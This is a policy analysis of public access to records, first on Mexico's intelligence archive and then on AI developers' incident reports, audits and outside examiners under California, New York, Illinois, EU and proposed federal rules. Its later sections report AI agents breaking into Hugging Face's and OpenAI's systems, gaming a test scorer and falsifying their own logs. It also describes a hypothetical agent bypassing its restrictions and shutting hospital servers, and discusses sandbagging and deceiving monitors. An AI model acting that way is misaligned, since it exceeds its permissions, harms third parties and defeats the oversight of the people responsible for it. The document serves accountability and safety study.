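Wisser and Blanco-Rivera report that even after the transfer, the archive let an archivist from the intelligence service control access to the files. Readers at first had no guide to the collection, and later only the archivist could search its card catalogue. The historian Alexander Aviña, who was studying guerrilla groups in Guerrero, visited in 2005 and dealt with an archivist who had worked for the directorate itself. The man asked tensely whether Aviña came from Guerrero. Aviña got his documents, but years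 later he still wondered why the archivist had asked.

Historians made good use of the files, and the archive described the collection as open in early 2014. The legal consequences were slight. After the opening, a special prosecutor charged the former president Luis Echeverría over the Tlatelolco killings, but the courts later dismissed the case. Wisser and Blanco-Rivera say that access led to no criminal prosecutions, which is a little too strong if they mean that no case followed the opening.

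In 2015 the national archive began to restrict the directorate's files on privacy grounds, and researchers who had read the originals often had to use redacted copies. The files contain gossip and statements that the police obtained by torture, so privacy is a real concern, but redaction can also remove the names of the officers responsible. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador ordered the intelligence archives reopened in 2019. Four years later, researchers on a government truth commission complained that the army was still withholding and hiding records.

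The access law had also created an independent institute that could order federal agencies to release information. In 2014 a constitutional amendment made it autonomous, with binding decisions that the government could challenge in the Supreme Court only on national security grounds. For an ordinary requester, going to the institute was much cheaper and faster than filing a lawsuit.

López Obrador called the institute expensive and ineffective against corruption, and his party's majority in Congress voted to abolish it. It closed in March 2025, under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum. Mexicans can still request records, but a body under the government's anti-corruption ministry now hears appeals against federal agencies. If the army refuses a request, the requester must first appeal to another part of the same government, and can get an independent decision only by going to court.

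## What laws and bills let outsiders see of AI developers' records

Anyone can send the CIA a request for records, but most access laws do not cover private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders can usually request a developer's record only after the developer has filed it with a government agency, and they can see no more than the developer filed.

The agency may still have grounds to refuse. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court made the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information easier to use. Lower courts had generally required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's unpublished test results would probably qualify. If the agency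 decides to release them anyway, the developer can sue to stop it. The exemption for classified records could also apply, for example to tests of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon.

South Africa is an exception because its constitution gives everyone access to information that another person holds if they need it to exercise or protect a right. The Promotion of Access to Information Act (2000) sets out how to request it from a company. Someone injured by an AI system could ask the developer for its incident log. The developer could refuse in order to protect trade secrets. But it would have to release the log if the log revealed a serious and imminent danger to the public or a substantial breach of the law, and the public interest in releasing it clearly outweighed the harm. Someone whose request is refused can complain to a regulator or go to court.

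South African courts have been strict about whether a person needs a record to protect a right. In *Unitas Hospital v Van Wyk* (2006), a widow who was considering a lawsuit over her husband's death asked a private hospital for a report on nursing conditions there. Most of the judges sided with the hospital because she could start her lawsuit without the report. A journalist with a general interest in AI safety would find it even harder to show that she needed a developer's records for this purpose. If the developer kept its logs in California, a South African order to release them might also be hard to enforce.

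### What developers have to write down and publish

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on companies that train the most powerful AI models. As of December 2026, only California's is in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. It places heavier duties on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

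A large developer must publish, and follow, a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far it involved outside evaluators. The public therefore sees the developer's own summary, which may leave out most of the evaluation record.

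The developer may redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted information for five years. SB 53 has no similar retention rule for test logs, so a company could summarise a test, redact nothing and then delete the log. If the summary was materially misleading, the company would have broken the law, but it would also have deleted the best evidence of the violation.

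Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator will share enforcement with the attorney general.

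The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also adopts most of California's publication rules. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives the same starting date, 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit until 2028.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives officials more access to companies' files. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test for that risk and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

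A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a report on each model and keep their documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Officials in Brussels may therefore have a much fuller record than officials in California, while the public sees less.

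### What an incident report contains and who can request it

California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Illinois uses the same definition.

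An incident report in California can be very short. The state asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use. The developer does not have to attach any logs. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

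Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would add to these rules or replace them. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a report whenever a developer lost control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would also cover some near misses, such as an attack that failed only because a third party happened to intervene.

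| Law or bill | Status | Deadline for an incident report | Can the public request the report? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
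| EU, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, but with broad exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, text of 22 July 2026 | 72 hours | No express exemption | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill, text of 23 June 2026 | 7 days | No | $2 million per violation per day |

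Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gives the New York deadline, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the exemption. The penalties come from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), which is less authoritative than the statute.

The exemptions in California and Illinois go further than the usual protection for trade secrets or security. An official can refuse a request for an incident report without finding anything sensitive in it or weighing the public interest in releasing it. The exemptions also have no end date, so a report stays exempt even after the developer has fixed the fault.

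California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify limiting public access to official records. The Legislature's one-sentence justification is that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but a weak reason to withhold the developer's name five years later.

The exemption covers the reports, but not everything an agency writes about them. A requester might obtain a count of the reports received, or an official's emails about a delay, if no other exemption applied. In Illinois, a drafting error leaves some doubt about whether the exemption covers reports from employees who warn the state of a danger. The act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but its protections for employees are in section 20. If someone sued, a court would probably correct the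 mistake.

Each state will produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents instead of releasing the individual reports. California's yearly reports begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California and Illinois officials may also pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. A legislator could then question a developer about an incident that the public cannot read about.

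Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access law, lets any EU citizen or resident request documents that the Commission holds, including those it has received from companies. The Commission can refuse if releasing a document would harm public security. It can also refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 78 of the AI Act separately requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code.

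It is not settled how Article 78 fits with the access regulation. EU courts already let the Commission presume that documents in its competition case files can be withheld, without examining each one, and it may well claim the same presumption for AI investigations. A requester who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and after that can either complain to the European Ombudsman, who can only recommend release, or sue in the General Court. Requesters are still better off than in California, where they can go to court but the judge would have little to decide beyond whether the document was an incident report.

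### Challenging a redaction or a missing report

Neither California nor Illinois gives readers a procedure for challenging a developer's redactions as excessive. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the Illinois act says it creates no private right to sue over violations. Neither act requires developers to file unredacted copies of what they publish, so the attorney general would have to suspect an improper redaction without having seen the redacted text.

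SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalties apply only to large ones. A company below the $500 million threshold that did not report a death would break the law but face no fine under it. Illinois likewise requires all frontier developers to report but penalizes only the large ones.

The FRONTIER Act would put more checks on redactions. Developers would have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of any document they redacted for publication. For the most detailed safety assessments, the department's under secretary for AI security could review a redaction and would have 30 days to decide whether the developer had redacted too much. But only the under secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could start such a review, so a journalist who doubted a redaction would have to persuade one of them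 to act.

The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. This would probably displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, though lawyers could argue about whether existing obligations count as new. Outsiders would gain a federal system with stronger powers, but if the department enforced it weakly, states could do little under their own laws.

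Employees can also disclose a concealed record. In California and Illinois, developers may not punish staff who work on safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These two states' acts do not protect staff who give the same information to a newspaper.

### What auditors may see

From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor is allowed to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor read the material on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. These limits may be tolerable for a ten-page policy, but an auditor who has to compare thousands of test results from memory is unlikely to find many of the problems in them.

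The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and publication, but does not have to repeat any tests or judge whether the framework is strict enough. A developer could therefore pass by carefully following a weak framework.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment by Duflo and colleagues. The Illinois General Assembly banned financial ties between developer and auditor and payments that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still replace an auditor who criticises it. Illinois did not adopt the random assignment, central payment or repeat checks tested in Gujarat.

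Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, and officials who ask for access to the report are entitled only to a redacted version. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a statement from the sponsor's party, presents the law as a remedy for the public's reliance on trust. The law reduces that reliance because an outside auditor will have read the full documents, but officials will still have to trust the developer's choice of what to black out.

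California's SB 813 makes outside review of AI developers easier without requiring it. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments of AI safety. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but developers do not have to hire them. Approved organisations must publish yearly reports on their methods and funding, which they may redact, but they do not have to report what they found at any company.

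CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 813, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as passed on 9 September 2026. Both laws take effect in January 2027 under California's usual timetable. They could make it easier to find a competent auditor, but neither requires developers to give auditors access.

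The FRONTIER Act has the strongest audit rules of these laws and bills. Large developers would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation's staff could see unredacted records, interview employees and examine systems. It would have to judge at least every six months whether the safeguards were adequate, and disclose any material limit on its access.

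These verifiers would send their reports to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress an unfavorable one. The department could also order an extra assessment after an incident. Verifiers and developers would have to keep the supporting material for at least five years. The public would get a redacted copy of each report, but the bill exempts the department's copies from the Freedom of Information Act.

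On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives outsiders no legal right to see the companies' records.

### One incident in California, Illinois and the EU

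Suppose that in March 2028 a company that runs hospital computer systems in Los Angeles, Chicago and Lyon tells an AI agent to free up storage. The agent bypasses its restrictions and shuts down servers in all three cities, and a patient dies in each. The underlying model comes from a large developer that has signed the EU code, and the laws have not changed since 2026.

The developer holds three important records:

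- a log of everything the agent did
- the results of a test before release, in which the model exceeded its permissions in 6 of 200 runs
- messages in which managers decided that this failure rate was acceptable

At noon on Monday 6 March, the developer concludes that it lost control of its model. If the agent still endangers other patients, both American laws require the developer to alert a suitable authority by noon on Tuesday. Its report to Illinois is due by noon on Thursday, and its report to California by 21 March. The EU code allows two days if the shutdown seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Otherwise it allows ten days, because somebody died.

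| | What a citizen sees | What an auditor sees | What a regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer's published summary of its tests, and later a yearly report that combines all incidents | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to hire one | A short incident report |
| Illinois | The same, and a redacted audit report | Potentially all three records | A short incident report and the redacted audit report |
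| EU | Any summary the developer has published, and perhaps parts of what it filed | All three records if the Commission appoints experts and gives them access | A detailed incident report, and any further documents it needs to check compliance |

A Los Angeles resident who asks for the incident report will be refused. She may later learn from the yearly report that California received, say, four reports and that one involved a death. The developer's published summary might mention that the model "occasionally" exceeded its permissions. Unless the developer names itself or somebody leaks the report, she may not be able to connect the summary with the death.

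California's Office of Emergency Services will know which developer was responsible, but it may have only a few paragraphs written by the developer, which do not have to mention the 6 failures in 200 runs. SB 53 does not expressly empower the office to demand the log or the managers' messages. The attorney general could seek them in an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need some reason to think the developer had broken the law.

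In Chicago, the auditor could find all three records. The audit does not directly cover the state's rules on incident reports, which are in a different section of the act. But the auditor must check whether the developer followed its own framework, which must explain how the developer responds to incidents. The auditor might not arrive until months after the deaths, and the developer could then black out the finding before the report reached officials.

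The AI Office in Brussels would learn the most. Under the code, the developer's report must describe the chain of events and what the developer knows of the root cause. The Commission can then demand further documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A resident of Lyon could ask for these documents, but the Commission would probably refuse while it was investigating.

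Unlike other citizens, the patients' families can seek the developer's records through a lawsuit. If they sue in an American court, their lawyers can use discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, to demand the log, the test results and the messages. A judge may forbid the lawyers to publish what they receive, and a settlement could keep it secret permanently. Even so, the families might see more than the regulator that oversees the company.

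If the agent had shut down the same servers but nobody had been hurt, neither California nor Illinois would normally require a report, even though the pre-release test would have been just as worrying. The FRONTIER Act would require a report because it covers any loss of control.

### Should incident reports stay confidential?

Supporters of confidential filing argue that developers will be more candid if they know their reports won't be made public. American aviation offers some support for this view. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report unsafe events to NASA. The agency removes their names before sharing the reports, and people are more likely to admit a mistake when they won't lose their job for it.

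The argument is strongest for near misses and for details that a developer could legally leave out. It is weaker for deaths, which are hard to hide and which a large developer has to report anyway. Aviation also treats accidents differently from near misses. NASA's confidential reporting scheme does not protect people who report accidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates major crashes and publishes reports that identify the airline.

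The AI Incident Reporting Act goes furthest in offering developers secrecy in exchange for candour. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against that developer in court, and governments generally could not use the information to regulate or penalise the developer. Officials could still use the information to prevent harm or to punish the developer for breaking the reporting rules, and anyone could still sue with evidence obtained independently. The Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing serious danger. The bill does not require any public report, even an anonymous one.

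Such protection may well produce fuller reports, but it makes them less useful for accountability. If the developer in the hospital example told the department about the 6 failures in 200 runs, a regulator who wanted to penalise the developer would have to get the test results from another source. The developer might even report an embarrassing fact early so that officials could not use the report against it.

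Security is another good reason for confidentiality. A report might explain exactly how the agent got round its restrictions, and a criminal could try the same method on another hospital. Competitors could also learn how a developer tests and trains its models. These concerns justify withholding technical details, in some cases for years, but rarely the whole report, because an agency could remove the sensitive passages and release the rest.

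Combined figures also make it hard to see whether one company is getting worse. Suppose six developers report 14 incidents in one year and 12 in the next. An official could fairly call the 14 percent drop progress, even if one developer's incidents rose from two to nine while the combined total for the other five fell from 12 to three. Customers and investors would want to know which developer had the increase.

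Anonymity also works badly in such a small industry. If the yearly report said that an AI agent had shut down hospitals in three cities, readers would quickly identify the developer. To keep the developer anonymous, the agency would have to leave out the facts that would help outsiders understand what went wrong.

When a company has to notify more than 500 Californians of a data breach, state law also requires it to send a sample of the notice to the attorney general, who publishes it online with the company's name. The public can then see which company lost the data without learning how to repeat the theft. Californians currently have no similar way to look up which company's AI model caused a death. The state could publish a notice of each AI incident with the developer's name, the date and the harm, and keep the technical report confidential.

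## Outside examiners at AI developers: proposals and cases

The new AI laws leave most evaluation and incident records with the developer, so outsiders have mostly needed its permission to read them. In January 2026 two groups of researchers proposed ways to give examiners deeper and more regular access. That summer OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records of a serious incident, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

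### Why published documents are not enough

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts regularly check developers' safety claims against non-public information. They support publishing more, but doubt that outsiders can judge from published information alone whether to trust a developer. Some details should stay secret because they would help someone bypass a safeguard, and others mean little to readers without technical training. A developer that writes its own summary can also soften a bad result or leave out the test conditions.

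Suppose a developer announces that its new model completed only 2 percent of a set of hacking tasks. To judge that figure, a reader would need to know whether the safety filters were on, how many attempts the model had at each task, and whether the developer ran harder tests it did not mention. An announcement that leaves out those facts is what Fox calls opaque transparency.

Brundage and colleagues expect the problem to get worse. Developers may use their most dangerous models only inside the company, where no customer can test them. More capable models may also deliberately perform badly when they detect a test, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

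Even an accurate finding can mislead if it covers only one part of a company. An auditor might approve the public product while staff use a riskier model internally. The developer might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm when software splits a job into many innocent-looking steps. The company might also keep the model's weights on a poorly defended server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

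### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | The model's answers and reasoning, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Testers found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, hidden models, any deliberate concealment |
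| 2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its own rules for release | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, including internal messages about safety | The developer has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself |
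| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The developer is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1 the auditor accepts most of the developer's statements without checking them. At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests and compares written policies with what staff do. Level 4 is based partly on how arms control treaties are verified, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

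They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. They were unsure about the higher levels but thought they might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They count a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first level 1 audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

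Sampling limits what an auditor can establish at level 2. In the hospital example, there were six failures in 200 test runs. An auditor who read 20 randomly chosen logs would miss all six about 53 percent of the time. To be sure of finding them, the auditor would need either all the logs or a reliable way to search them.

Developers' reluctance to open their files and a shortage of qualified auditors are probably bigger obstacles than money. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just large enough to fall under California's heavier duties. Some of the proposal's nearly 50 authors have a stake in it because they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all evaluate models. That is a reason to look closely at what the proposal would demand of auditors as well as developers.

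### How little time and information weaken a finding

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deal with a narrower task, testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means. They suggest three access levels:

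- AL1 lets evaluators put questions to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. It might suit a small update to an existing model.
- AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information. It might suit a new model that is much more capable than the last.
- AL3 gives evaluators full access, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information. It might suit cases where the decision to release the model depends on the result.

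These levels describe the access an evaluator receives, whereas Brundage and colleagues' levels describe how far others can rely on the evaluator's conclusion. An evaluator with AL3 access but only two days to use it could still produce a weak finding.

Limited access mostly leads evaluators to miss dangers. Suppose an evaluator asks a model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses. Unless the evaluator can also test a version without refusals, he cannot tell whether the model is able to answer. If it is, a criminal who gets round the refusal will get the answer. Information about the developer's own tests would also help, because the evaluator could look for dangers those tests missed.

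Evaluators need time because some dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, an evaluator with time for only 100 runs has about a 37 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 500 runs, that chance falls below 1 percent. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They note that longer evaluations also protect developers from false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test to see whether a worrying result was a fluke.

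More access would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about how a model will behave in other settings. A model that behaves well in 500 test runs may later be used in a situation unlike any of them.

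### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 28 July METR published a proposal for independent inquiries into incidents of this kind, and the next day it agreed terms with OpenAI for one. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe the inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

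OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July, then invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of an OpenAI model to analyse the records.

OpenAI chose the period the outside examiners would study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated the incident, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. They also did not cover similar behaviour during training since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

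The investigators could therefore find out what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI's managers should have prevented it. Unlike the agents, OpenAI can answer to a court or a parliament, so an inquiry into accountability would have started with the questions the agreement left out.

METR's own account of what a thorough inquiry needs, as The Decoder summarises it, is a useful standard for judging the access.

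| What METR says a thorough inquiry needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, but not of the main model, which OpenAI had shut down |
| Complete transcripts, or working copies of the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
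| The ability to search training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was outside the agreed scope |

Each transcript logs one agent's actions and reasoning. On the first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out gaps in the records, and on the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. It found these with a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its findings would have rested on about a fifth of the transcripts, selected by the company whose agents had caused the incident. The later visits led the investigators to expand and revise their report significantly.

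The investigators also tested whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. The method is good because anyone trying to hide a missing transcript would also have to remove every message that agent sent. But OpenAI had supplied both collections, so the test could not reveal anything missing from both.

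A complete log can also be false. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of its own record. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out more sophisticated ones.

### Reading 70,000 messages

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take one person almost 390 hours. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours in total.

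The transcripts were far longer, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. Even if each had contained only a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300.

The investigators therefore had their own AI agents do most of the reading, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two collections. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

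The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose conduct they were examining. They did not catch it lying, but it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and it once failed to make clear that an act had been plainly deceptive. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

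Software could not replace knowledge of how the company worked. The investigators at first thought that a recurring word in the messages meant a phase of some joint project. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Conversations with OpenAI's researchers also helped them understand how the company had assembled the records.

A right to read these files would do little for most people. The Rajasthan villagers who heard council accounts read aloud could compare them with what they remembered, but people outside OpenAI have no such memories of what its agents did. A journalist with a copy of every file would still need powerful search tools, a large budget to run them and someone who understood the test. Even short summaries can be inaccurate, as when Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), published a week after the report, said that "thousands"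 of agents had collaborated on the board.

The examination gave the public facts that outsiders could not otherwise have obtained. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The investigators also explained how the test had encouraged cheating. The test's makers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its targets could not be broken into in the intended way, which left many agents with an impossible task.

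OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators had not seen this report before it was published, and their agreement did not cover checking it, so readers got two accounts of the incident but no independent check of OpenAI's.

The agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and later events suggest that this question mattered. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the Hugging Face revelations led to a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 incidents at OpenAI that he says showed a "loss of control".

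### Who decided what the public could read

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and general terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used.

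The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and they wrote that it had not. Readers have to take their word for this, but that is better than having only OpenAI's word. Like the special master in the Iran rescue case, the investigators had seen the originals and could tell others whether the deletions mattered.

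OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that their decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by a concern that developers might not invite outsiders in after the next incident if they were too harsh, though they stand by their conclusions.

The footnote is an unusually candid description of a pressure that no redaction rule can remove. METR can examine the next incident only if a developer lets it in, whereas a judge who rules against the CIA will still receive the next case.

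### What followed the pledges of September

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon made the same promise. These "embedded" evaluators could watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, instead of testing it for a few days before release. The White House accord also includes independent evaluation, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that the accord does not explain how it should work.

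Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic replied that evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications if it has worked with them before, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

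Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. Evaluators had argued in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, that nobody should examine a developer with which they do other significant business. Faculty may do honest work, but an unfavourable report could harm a partnership that its parent company values.

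Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits, which would use their own money. METR is investigating incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems. In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

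On 16 November OpenAI named four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Six people will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It can set its own priorities within that run.
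- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These arrangements give outsiders more access than they had before. Apollo will see unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls well short of an employee's. He also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a check Illinois will require auditors to make from 2028.

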